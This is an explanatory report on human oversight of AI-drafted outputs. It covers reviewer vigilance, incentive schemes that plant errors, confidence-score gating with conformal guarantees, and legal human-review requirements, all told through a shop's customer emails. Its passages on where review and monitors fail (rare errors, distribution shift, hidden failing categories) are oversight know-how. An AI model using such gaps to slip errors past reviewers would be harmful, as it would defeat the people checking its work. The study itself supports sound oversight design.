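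*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that omissions were the hardest errors for both people and models to detect. For example, a reply that offers a refund but leaves out the deadline for claiming it contains nothing that looks wrong.

### Rare errors

People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment, in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

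In 1,000 images, that means they overlooked 35 targets when there were 500 and 3 when there were 10. If reviewers of text behave similarly, fewer errors would get past them when the model is better, even though they would miss a larger share of the errors. But 1,000 checks would find only 7 errors instead of 465, so finding each one would take about 66 times as many checks.

The effect can be larger. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous ones, although they knew the 10% figure in advance.

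Taking a majority vote among several students made this worse. If each reviewer is more likely than not to miss an error, most of the group will probably miss it too. Suppose three employees each catch 40% of wrong replies and miss errors independently. A majority will catch only about 35%. If the shop instead holds a reply whenever any of the three objects, it will catch about 78%, but it will also hold more correct replies.

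Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and attribute most missed rare targets to mind wandering. Epping and colleagues found a partial remedy on a medical labelling platform where 20% of the cells to be labelled were cancerous. Workers missed fewer cancerous cells when half of the images they got feedback on were cancerous. The shop could likewise train its reviewers on a set of replies, many of which contain errors.

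All of these experiments used images. Finding a wrong refund in a paragraph is a different task, so the effect may be smaller or larger for people who check text.

### People and models together

A reviewer can also make outputs worse by overruling a model that was right. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed each difference in performance as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

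People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23). When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person reduced performance (*g* = −0.54). Two tasks from one study, with the same design and an equally accurate AI, show this pattern.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
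|---|---|---|---|
| Spot fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identify birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Removing the person would have raised accuracy by 4 percentage points on the hotel-review task and lowered it by 17 points on the bird task. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to trust the machine.

In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is close to what a reviewer does. However, most of the systems did not use generative AI, and about 85% of the results came from tasks with a fixed set of options. When the task was to create something, people and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone, but the difference was not statistically significant.

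*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), the researchers' update, covers only generative AI and draws on 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also measured AI alone, the combination again did worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.35). AI agents found and read the papers, and the researchers checked only small samples by hand, so some of the numbers are probably wrong. But such errors are unlikely to have reproduced the earlier result by chance. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task.

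In a 2024 trial of 50 physicians, described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, those with a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without one scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. But in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone, and they improved even on questions the AI could not solve by itself.

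The shop can find out which case applies by having employees answer some emails without seeing the model's draft. If their replies are worse than the model's, letting them rewrite its drafts freely may lower the average quality. Employees might still be useful for one narrow check, such as comparing the refund with the order record.

### Where review clearly helps

Doctors who dictate their notes have long had to correct speech-recognition errors. According to *For the record*, a review of speech-recognition tools in healthcare, human review reduced clinically significant errors in these notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, a relative reduction of about 88%.

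A language model's drafts can benefit in the same way. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 drafts that found one fabrication, a record of a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Six physicians each turned that draft into a final note, and all but the least experienced removed the fabrication. One error is too few to give a catch rate, but it shows that a reviewer needs to know how the patient was treated. Someone with only the draft would have no reason to doubt the splint.

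A reviewer without first-hand knowledge can get independent evidence from another source. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which contained deliberate errors. Some physicians also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others. The trial can't show which of the two additions helped. The traffic light would work less well on natural errors that all the models share.

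Making a draft easier to read does not ensure that reviewers catch more errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display of an AI agent's requirements and assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but their accuracy hardly changed.

### Paying reviewers to stay alert

Even a reviewer who has the right evidence must examine it to catch errors. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School found that keeping reviewers vigilant costs more as the model improves. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* calls this the human-AI contracting paradox. If the model is nearly always right, a reviewer who approves everything unread is nearly always right too, so pay based on results barely rewards checking.

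Suppose the shop pays a bonus $B$ for each correct reply. A careful check catches 80% of errors and costs the employee effort worth 20 cents. If a share $p$ of drafts is wrong, checking raises the chance of the bonus by $0.8p$. The employee will therefore check only if

$$0.8\,p\,B \geq 0.20.$$

| Share of drafts that are wrong | Bonus needed per correct reply |
|---|---|
| 10% | $2.50 |
| 1% | $25 |
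| 0.1% | $250 |

The shop would pay the bonus on almost every reply. With 10,000 replies a month and 1% of drafts wrong, it would spend about $250,000 a month to prevent 80 errors. A $25 fine for each missed error would create the same incentive, but the theory rules out negative pay.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that this problem arises whenever pay depends only on the accuracy of the finished work. The pay needed to sustain any given effort then grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero. They propose planting errors and paying employees to find them. If the shop puts a known error into 5% of drafts, a $5 bonus for each one caught is enough, because 0.05 × 0.8 × $5 is 20 cents. The bonuses cost about $2,000 a month however good the model becomes. This works only if employees can't tell planted errors from real ones, and the shop must correct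 any planted errors they miss before the reply goes out. The shop can also use the planted errors to estimate $k$.

The proof assumes that reviewers respond only to pay and effort, and that the firm can't observe their effort. Real employees may take pride in their work, and the shop can get some idea of who is checking from its publishing log.

### More output than people can read

Vigilant reviewers can still run out of time. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, states the limit as

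$$V \times L \leq C,$$

where $V$ is the number of outputs, $L$ the time a proper review takes and $C$ the reviewers' total time. An employee with 150 hours a month can give 9,000 replies a minute each. At 18,000 replies, the employee must either leave half of them unread or spend 30 seconds on each.

Reviewers seem to do worse when they have less time. Naito cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application when they are promoted. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

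Hiring more reviewers prevents overload only for a while if the volume of work keeps growing by a constant percentage. At 30% growth a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones the overload by 2.6 years. This argument applies best where anybody can submit work. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to AI drafting. A shop that uses a model to write product descriptions, however, can publish fewer of them.

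### Keeping skill in reserve

If the shop lets an LLM judge screen the drafts first, its employees have fewer errors to find and get less practice at finding them. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model what happens when such a checker stops working. In their model, people and the checker both supply evidence about errors. A better checker makes extra human skill less useful while it works, so the organisation pays for less practice and its employees become less skilled.

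| Automated checker | Errors caught while it works | When it first fails | Five periods later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% |
| Intermediate | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% |
| Most informative | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% |

In these simulations, the organisation bears the full harm from errors and foresees the loss of skill. Its choice still minimises expected costs because failures of the checker are uncommon. Catching at least half of the errors during any failure would raise its costs, by about 15% with the best checker.

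Retraining reviewers after the checker fails comes too late to help with the first decisions. If skill fades by 10% per period and new training takes four periods to help, reviewers need about 37% more skill than the minimum when the failure begins.

The closest real evidence comes from colonoscopy. After clinics introduced AI that points out growths, doctors' adenoma detection rate without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Gan and Gan note that this study was observational, so changes in effort or in the patients could also explain the drop.

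How much practice people need is uncertain. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models people as learning mainly from the AI's failures, so the more reliable the AI is, the more cases they must do themselves. In that model, radiologists would have to read more than nine in ten scans without decisive help from the AI, which would defeat the purpose of buying it. Gan and Gan think exercises with planted errors could replace some routine practice, if tests show that the exercises maintain the skill.

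### Dropping review or not deploying the model

If reviewers catch few errors, a firm could conclude that it should stop paying for review and release the outputs without it, or that it shouldn't use the model for this task because the safeguard it was counting on doesn't work. Wharton lists both among the rational responses to the contracting paradox, along with choosing a less reliable model that keeps people engaged.

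Suppose 3% of the model's drafts are wrong, while an employee who researches and writes replies by hand gets 0.5% wrong. As before, writing by hand costs $2.15 and checking a draft costs 36 cents. If an error costs $L$, the expected cost per reply is $0.03L$ for releasing the draft without review, $0.36 + (1-k)\,0.03L$ for reviewing it and $2.15 + 0.005L$ for writing by hand. The cheapest choice depends on $k$ and $L$.

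| Share of errors reviewers catch | Release unread if an error costs | Review if an error costs | Write by hand if an error costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Under $86 | Never | Over $86 |
| 30% | Under $40 | $40 to $112 | Over $112 |
| 90% | Under $13 | Over $13 | Never |

If reviewers catch only 10% of errors, review is never the best choice. The shop should send the model's replies about late parcels without review and have an employee write the replies about car seats. If reviewers catch 30%, review is worthwhile for moderately serious errors. If they catch 90%, reviewed drafts contain fewer errors than replies written by employees, so the shop has no reason to have employees write them.

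Writing replies by hand makes sense only if employees are more accurate than the model. If they also got 3% of replies wrong, writing by hand would never be the cheapest choice. In the study of discharge notes, the model's drafts left out six details, but 58% of the notes physicians wrote by hand for the same patients left out the same detail.

A third option is to fix the review process. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that people can oversee AI agents only if they know the system's limits, can see what it does, can control it and can step in before the harm is done. They write that without these conditions, a reviewer mainly serves to take the blame. The shop might show reviewers the order record, plant errors for them to find and give them a full minute per reply. If that raised the share of errors caught from 10% to 90%, even replies about car seats could start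 from a model's draft.

Naito argues that weak oversight does not become acceptable once AI has a lower error rate than people. Where errors do severe harm, he says, the total number of failures is what matters. If a model halves the error rate but the organisation triples its output, 50% more people receive something wrong.

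## Releasing some outputs and reviewing the rest

An employee who doesn't have time to read every reply properly could read only half and spend twice as long on each, but this helps only if the shop can tell which replies don't need review. In selective automation, the shop tries to identify these replies by having a program give each draft a confidence score. The shop sends the drafts that score at or above a threshold, and an employee reviews the rest.

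### Coverage and error rate

Suppose the model writes 10,000 replies a month, 300 of them are wrong, and a score sorts them into three bands.

| Score | Replies | Wrong replies | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6,000 | 30 | 0.5% |
| Middle | 3,000 | 90 | 3% |
| Low | 1,000 | 180 | 18% |

Coverage is the share of outputs that the shop releases without review. Ahuja calls the remaining share the review burden. If the shop releases only the high band, coverage is 60% and 0.5% of the released replies are wrong. If it releases the middle band too, coverage rises to 90% and the error rate to 1.3%. With an error tolerance of 1%, the shop has to review the middle band.

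Whether review is worthwhile also depends on the cost of an error. If reviewers catch 30% of errors, reviewing the top two bands prevents 36 errors a month and takes 150 hours, or about $90 per error prevented. If they catch 90%, the cost falls to about $30.

Sorting also means that reviewers see errors more often. In the low band, 18% of drafts are wrong, compared with 3% overall, so reviewers who miss errors when they are rare might do better there. But the study of 122 low-confidence questions suggests that these may also be the errors people are worst at correcting.

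Even a perfect score has to leave some drafts for review. Let $\mu$ be the share of all drafts that are wrong, $\alpha$ the error tolerance and $C$ the coverage. Correct drafts must make up at least $1-\alpha$ of those released, and only $1-\mu$ of all drafts are correct, so $C(1-\alpha) \leq 1-\mu$. The share held for review is therefore at least

$$1 - C \geq \frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) recommends calculating this minimum first. For the shop, it is only about 2%, or 202 replies. With the score in the table, the shop has to hold 4,000 because the score can't separate the wrong replies in the middle band from the correct ones. If 30% of drafts were wrong, the minimum would be 29%, whatever score the shop used.

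### Where the scores come from

Ahuja's detectability test measures what researchers call discrimination, the probability that a random correct answer scores higher than a random wrong one.

The score that takes the least extra computation is an average of the probabilities the model assigned to each token in its answer. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, found that discrimination fell from 80% to 64% when the average also covered formatting and an accompanying explanation. Some companies that sell access to models don't provide these probabilities.

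The shop can also ask the model how confident it is. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), four models' stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones little better than guessing, with a discrimination of only 53–60%. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 leading models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate one was not the best calibrated, and that newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones.

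An LLM judge can score another model's answer by estimating the probability that the answer is correct. These scores are subject to the judging biases described earlier, such as a judge's preference for its own outputs.

Another option is to have the model answer several times and count how often the answers agree. Kotte compared six scores on eight datasets, using openly available models, and agreement among ten answers was the best at separating right answers from wrong ones on seven of them. *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* (2026) kept 1,665 answers on which three attempts agreed, and only three were wrong. When the researchers instead kept the 1,724 answers with the highest token probabilities, 48 were wrong. The extra attempts cost money, and agreement doesn't catch errors that the model repeats every time, such as quoting an outdated returns policy.

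Finally, engineers can train a small classifier to predict whether an answer is correct. The classifier can use only the question and the answer, or it can use the model's internal states, which are the numbers the model computes while it processes text. Both versions need thousands of graded answers for training. The second also needs access to the internal states, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't give their customers.

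### Why calibration is not enough

If 97% of the shop's replies are correct and a program gives every reply a score of 0.97, the score is perfectly calibrated. But it is useless for sorting, because the shop must either release all the replies or hold them all. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) makes the same point with a model that is right 30% of the time and always reports 30% confidence.

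A model's estimates of its own success can also be far too high and still rank problems usefully. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its chances of settling open conjectures in geometry. Its estimates averaged 62% across 87 problems, but it solved only nine. The estimates still had a discrimination of 71%. The model solved three of the eight problems it gave a chance in the 80s and two of the 42 it gave a chance in the 50s.

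A common summary measure, the Brier score, mixes the two properties. It is the average squared gap between the score and the outcome, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. It splits into three parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability error} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}.$$

The Brier score combines reliability error, which measures poor calibration, resolution, which measures how much accuracy differs between high-scoring and low-scoring answers, and uncertainty, which depends only on the model's overall accuracy. In Alves and Vermeersch's data, the model's stated confidence had a reliability error of 0.006 and a resolution of 0.012. Their classifier on internal states had a reliability error of 0.07 and a resolution of 0.064. The two Brier scores were almost the same, 0.15 and 0.16, although the classifier separated correct answers from incorrect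 ones far better.

Poor calibration is also the easier fault to repair. A few hundred graded answers can show, for example, that 80% of answers scored 0.6 are correct, and a program can then relabel the scores to match. This reduced the classifier's average calibration error from 0.22 to 0.006. Relabelling keeps the answers in the same order, so it can't improve the sorting. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) proves that such a correction leaves the trade-off between coverage and error rate unchanged.

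Calibration is useful even when a score already separates correct outputs from incorrect ones well. The cost rule from the section on review costs gives a cut-off as a probability, such as 0.97, and the shop can compare a calibrated score directly with that cut-off.

### How much each score releases

Alves and Vermeersch tested the scores on 10,705 questions that a small Google model, Gemma 2, had answered with 81% accuracy. For each score, they looked for the lowest threshold at which the released answers reached a given accuracy.

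| Score | Discrimination | Calibration error | Coverage at 90% accuracy | At 95% | At 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on internal states | 88% | 0.22 | 85.5% | 62.1% | 38.2% |
| Classifier on text (best of three at 95%) | 80% | 0.30 | 73.1% | 22.7% | 4.6% |
| Average token probability | 80% | 0.11 | 71.8% | 15.4% | 8.4% |
| Model built for yes-or-no decisions | 74% | 0.07 | 57.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
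| LLM judge | 72% | 0.07 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Stated confidence | 57% | 0.07 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The three scores with the smallest calibration errors released almost no answers at 95% accuracy. Two of them, the judge's score and the model's stated confidence, took only 13 and eight different values across all 10,705 answers, so the smallest possible change in the threshold could move thousands of answers between release and review.

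Discrimination isn't a sufficient guide either. The text classifier and the token probabilities tie on it at 80%, but at the 97% target the token probabilities release nearly twice as many outputs. Discrimination averages over all the scores, while the amount released at a strict target depends only on whether wrong answers are mixed in among the highest ones. A manager comparing products should therefore ask for coverage at the shop's own error tolerance.

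The classifier released 62.1% of the answers, which is impressive because even a perfect classifier could have released only about 85%. Of the answers it held back, 43% were wrong. The result held up when Alves and Vermeersch chose the threshold on nine-tenths of the answers and tested it on the rest.

This result may not carry over to other work, though. All the answers came from one two-billion-parameter model, which is tiny by current standards. About 98% of the questions came from SQuAD, a dataset where each answer is a phrase in a passage the model has just read. On the 164 questions from the other dataset, the differences between the scores were too uncertain to rank them. The LLM judge was the same small model grading its own answers, so its 0.5% is weak evidence of what a current, larger judge would release. Alves and Vermeersch left out agreement between repeated answers because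 of its cost. They work for Egen AI, a consulting company that sells AI services and funded the study, and their code is not public.

They then applied the scores to six datasets that the classifiers had not learned from. The model answered only 65% of these questions correctly. At a threshold of 0.5, the answers the internal-state classifier released were 88% accurate, down from 95% on the familiar data. A firm that kept its old threshold would have released more than twice the share of errors it expected. With a new threshold, the classifier could reach 95% accuracy again, but its coverage fell to 20.7%. That is a best case, because Alves and Vermeersch chose the threshold using the same answers they used to measure coverage. No other score could release more than 0.4% of the answers at that accuracy. The classifier is still the best of the six scores, but a shop would need graded examples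 of its own emails to know how much it could release.

### From a test result to a guarantee

A threshold may meet the tolerance in a test by luck. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) had GPT-4-turbo judge pairs of summaries and wanted it to agree with people at least 90% of the time. They chose the lowest threshold that achieved this on 500 graded pairs. On new pairs, that threshold met the target in only 47.5% of 1,000 trials. Because this method picks a threshold that only just passes, a little bad luck on new data can make it fail.

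*Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) offers a procedure that limits this risk. One model writes an answer, and a second model, the verifier, scores it from 0 to 1 and gives feedback. The first model can then revise its answer for up to ten rounds. A release rule consists of a threshold and a maximum number of rounds.

1. **Fix the terms.** The organisation sets its error tolerance, here 5%, and the chance it will accept of approving a rule that exceeds it, here 10%. It also lists the candidate rules. Cho and Sun use three thresholds (0.90, 0.95 and 1.00) and ten round limits, which makes 30 rules.
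2. **Grade pilot answers.** The program assigns each pilot task one of the thresholds at random and runs the workflow until an answer reaches it or ten rounds have passed. Experts grade only the answers that reach the threshold, because those are the ones a rule would release. If an answer passes in round three, its grade counts for every rule with that threshold and a limit of at least three rounds.
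3. **Test each rule.** If a rule would have released $R$ of the graded answers and $B$ of those were wrong, calculate how likely so few errors would be if its true error rate were exactly $\alpha$, the 5% tolerance:

$$p = P(\text{Bin}(R, \alpha) \leq B).$$

With 2 errors in 200 answers, $p$ is about 0.2%, which is strong evidence that the rule is safe. With 6 errors, $p$ is about 12%, so luck could easily explain why the observed error rate of 3% is below the tolerance.

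4. **Correct for the number of rules.** With 30 tests, an unsafe rule might pass by chance. The procedure therefore divides the 10% among the rules. Each ten-round rule receives a ninth of it, so $p$ must be at most about 1.1%, and the shorter rules share the rest. The program takes the rules with the strongest evidence first, relative to their shares. When a rule passes, its share goes to the remaining rules, and the first failure ends the testing.
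5. **Choose a rule.** The organisation uses the approved rule with the highest estimated coverage. If no rule passes, experts handle every task.

Cho and Sun prove that there is at most a 10% chance of ending up with a rule whose error rate exceeds the tolerance. The proof needs no assumptions about how the models work or whether the verifier's scores are meaningful. If the scores are poor, the 10% limit still holds, but the organisation will probably release very little.

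### The financial-report test

Cho and Sun tried the procedure on 8,495 questions about companies' financial reports, with GPT-5.4 mini writing the answers and GPT-6 Luna verifying them. After ten rounds, 88.65% of the answers were correct, so releasing everything would have exceeded the 5% limit. Average coverage on new questions was 2.5% with 1,000 graded answers, 11.45% with 2,000, 17.5% with 3,000 and 24.17% with 5,000. In every case, about 1.2% of the released answers were wrong.

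The extra grades made the organisation more certain about the workflow but did not improve it, although the averages suggest gradual progress. The approved rule hardly changed. It released an answer if the verifier gave it a perfect score within ten rounds, which covered 25% of the new questions. With 1,000 grades, the procedure approved the rule in only three of 30 trials and sent everything to experts in the other 27. With 5,000 grades, it chose the same rule in 29 trials.

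Much of the grading tested rules that were never going to pass. The two lower thresholds released most answers, so only about one in eight graded answers helped test the perfect-score rule. An organisation could test fewer thresholds to reduce grading, but it might leave out the best one.

Simpler rules did worse. One released an answer after three consecutive verifier scores of at least 0.95. It covered 82.1% of questions, but 7.4% of the released answers were wrong. Requiring three consecutive perfect scores released no wrong answers but covered only 1.3% of questions.

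The grades came from the dataset's answer key and a grading program, with no financial experts involved. Cho and Sun corrected both with the help of an AI coding tool and removed 377 questions whose answers they couldn't establish. Real graders will miss some errors, and the guarantee covers only the errors they recognise. If the shop's employees notice half of the wrong replies, a certified error limit of 5% could mean an actual error rate of 10%.

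The grading may still be worthwhile. At a minute each, 5,000 grades take 83 hours. A rule that releases a quarter of 10,000 monthly replies saves about 42 hours of review a month, so it makes up for the grading time in two months if nothing important changes in the meantime. For harder work, the grading may save no time. On 1,676 of the most difficult financial questions, no rule passed the procedure at a 5% tolerance even with 800 grades, although the best rule's error rate was about 1.5%.

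### Conformal risk control and judges that escalate

Cho and Sun's procedure is closely related to conformal risk control, a family of methods that use graded examples to set a threshold with a guaranteed error limit. However, the guarantees differ. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) notes that its limit holds on average over all the samples of examples a firm might have drawn. A firm has only one sample, so the error rate at its threshold may exceed the limit. Cho and Sun's guarantee is stricter because it limits the chance of this happening.

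Some conformal methods limit the chance that a request leads to a released wrong answer, which *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) distinguishes from the error rate among released answers. If the shop releases 20% of its replies without review and a fifth of those are wrong, 4% of all emails get a released wrong reply. The shop would meet a 5% limit on the first quantity, even though one in five customers who got an unreviewed reply got a wrong one.

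Jung and colleagues apply a similar test to LLM judges. A cheap judge passes a case to a stronger one if its confidence is below its threshold, and if no judge is confident enough, the system gives no verdict. They set the thresholds by starting with the strictest and lowering it until a test fails. To estimate confidence, they show the judge examples of several people's preferences and measure how much its imitations of those people agree with one another. With a target of 90% agreement with people, the chain of judges decided 55.7% of the summary comparisons and met the target in 90.8% of trials. Trusting GPT-4-turbo whenever it was at least 90% confident decided 89.6% of the comparisons but met the target in only 42% of trials. The shop could use such a chain to check refunds, with an employee as the last step. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) re-examines uncertain cases before abstaining,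 which lets it decide more of them.

### What the guarantee leaves out

All these guarantees assume that future inputs resemble the graded ones. The shop might grade replies in spring, then get kinds of email it has never tested during a postal strike in autumn. Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and used them on another, with a tolerance of 10%. The released answers exceeded that tolerance in 14 of 16 cases. The changes were severe, since the models got at least 40% of the new material wrong. In a milder test, Jung and colleagues set thresholds on text from one group of models and judged text from another, and they still met their target more than 90% of the time.

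The damage depends on how much has changed. A bound in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* implies that if 5% of emails are of a new kind and the rest are as before, the share of all emails that get a wrong reply without review can rise by at most five percentage points. The shop rarely knows this share of new emails in advance, so it may prefer a margin of safety. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) set one threshold on ordinary inputs and another on altered ones, then used the stricter of the two. This broke the error limit least often, but the paper says this pattern was noticed only afterwards and needs confirmation.

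Monitoring helps if it covers both released and held outputs. Kotte's monitor stayed within the limit in all 16 cases by holding answers back whenever it lacked evidence that they were safe. But it needs the correct answer for every input. The shop's reviewers supply correct answers only for the held replies, so the shop also needs to check a random sample of the released ones. Checking a sample can reveal a problem, but it doesn't provide the monitor's guarantee.

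Changing the model has the same effect as changing the inputs. Cho and Sun's proof requires both models and their instructions to stay fixed, so a new version from the supplier ends the guarantee even if it is better on average. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) describes a method that adjusts as it runs and that stayed within its error limits in all 20 repetitions while researchers kept updating a medical model. However, the method needs continual feedback about which answers were right, and an organization without that feedback has to repeat its pilot.

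The third gap, which exists even when nothing changes, is that an overall 5% limit can hide a category that is always wrong. If car seats make up 5% of the released replies, for example, every car-seat reply could be wrong without exceeding the limit. Lonkar warns of the same problem with weighted averages. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) recommends a separate limit for each category, which requires grading enough examples in each. The shop could also hold every car-seat reply for review, whatever its score.

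*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that using a confidence threshold to hold back uncertain cases usually raises average accuracy but can widen the accuracy gap between groups. A manager who sees only the average will therefore think the system is working well.

Coverage can also differ between languages. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026), a single threshold let GPT-6 Luna handle 59% of English requests without a person, but only 36% of Swahili requests and 27% of Javanese ones. Part of the gap remained even for requests that the model got right in both English and the other language. Setting a threshold for each language doesn't remove the gap, because the scores may be worse at separating right answers from wrong ones in some languages. When Grimbly tested seven openly available models on questions in 16 African languages,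 the models could answer only 7.6% of them while keeping their error rate as low as in English. Recalibrating the scores didn't raise that share. Translating the requests first reduces the gap, according to *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*. Otherwise, customers who write in Javanese will wait for an employee far more often than those who write in English, even if the replies they get are just as good.

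## Laws and professional rules that require a person

Some laws and professional rules require a person to be involved, however accurate the model is. These rules can apply because of a text's subject, its effect on somebody, its audience, or the profession of whoever signs it. For example, a hospital could find that a model's Spanish translations are better than its own translators' and still not be allowed to send them out without a person reading them first.

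| Rule | What triggers it | What a person must do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1557 regulation (US) | Critical, technical or accuracy-dependent text in health care | Review the machine translation | In force |
| GDPR, Article 22 (EU) | A decision with a legal or similarly significant effect on a person | Take part in the decision, or reconsider it on request if an exception applies | In force |
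| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | The same kind of effect | Usually, reconsider the decision on request | In force since February 2026 |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (EU) | A listed use, such as hiring or credit scoring | Oversee the system | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 50 (EU) | Text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Review the text, unless the publisher labels it as AI-generated | Applies since August 2026 |
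| Rule 11 (US federal courts) | A lawyer's signature on a court filing | Make a reasonable inquiry into the law and facts | In force |

### Health-care translations in the United States

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law of 2010, bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A regulation under it has covered machine translation since July 2024. According to eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, the government's online text of the regulation, a qualified human translator must review a machine translation if any one of these conditions holds:

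- the text is critical to the rights, benefits or meaningful access of a person with limited English
- accuracy is essential
- the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language

"Take one tablet twice a day" is simple language, but accuracy is essential, so the second condition applies. A consent form for surgery probably meets all three conditions, while a notice about the cafeteria's opening hours probably meets none. The conditions describe the text and its use, so using a better model doesn't change whether they are met.

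The reviewer also has to be qualified. *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024), a letter from the US Department of Health and Human Services, explains that a translator must have demonstrated proficiency in both written languages, use any specialised vocabulary accurately, and follow translators' ethics. A receptionist doesn't qualify just by saying she speaks Spanish.

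The letter allows for emergencies. A paramedic with no interpreter available may use machine translation immediately, but a qualified translator must check it as soon as practicable. By then the patient has already acted on the translation, so the check can only correct what happens next. Where none of the three conditions applies, the letter advises warning patients that the translation may contain errors. The letter isn't binding, and it dates from the previous administration.

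The regulation is still in force. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the same 2024 rule, but only where they extended sex discrimination to gender identity. The Federal Register notice (2026) does not list the translation paragraph among the void provisions, and it states that the rest of the rule remains in force.

Two other changes did not repeal the Section 1557 regulation. In 2025 President Trump withdrew an older executive order on language access. But Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Language-Access Requirements for Federally Funded Programs and Federal Agencies* explains that the duties of federally funded bodies and those of federal agencies rest on different legal authority, and an executive order can't repeal a regulation. In July 2026 HHS (2026) ended "disparate-impact" liability under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers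 practices that harm one group more than another without any intent to discriminate. That may weaken general complaints about poor language services, but the Section 1557 regulation requires a specific step, and a clinic that skips the translator violates it regardless of whether statistics show that one group was harmed more.

The regulation's wording fits newer uses of language models less well. If a clinic's chatbot answers a patient directly in Spanish, there is no English text for a translator to compare the answer with, and it is unclear whether the chatbot has translated anything. The clinic would still have to meet the regulation's general requirement that language assistance be accurate.

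### Decisions about people in the European Union

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing of their data if the decision has legal effects on them or "similarly significantly affects" them. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without human involvement.

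Most of the shop's emails fall well below this threshold. Being wrongly refused a €20 refund is annoying, but much less serious than being refused a loan. But if the shop lets customers pay in instalments, and a model reads the applications and sends the refusals, Article 22 probably applies.

The article makes exceptions if automating the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their own view, contest the result, and demand that a human step in. An employee then looks at the case only after the decision and only if the person asks, so the task is automated even though a human is available.

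Companies that can't use an exception need human involvement in the decision itself. In guidelines from 2018, the EU's data protection authorities wrote that this involvement must be more than a "token gesture". The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. An employee who approves each refusal after four seconds doesn't meet this standard. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this reasoning to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber had not shown that their role was much more than symbolic.

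The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The case involved SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, and a woman who was refused a loan after the lender received her SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time. If only the lender's final step counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score to the applicant, even though the lender couldn't.

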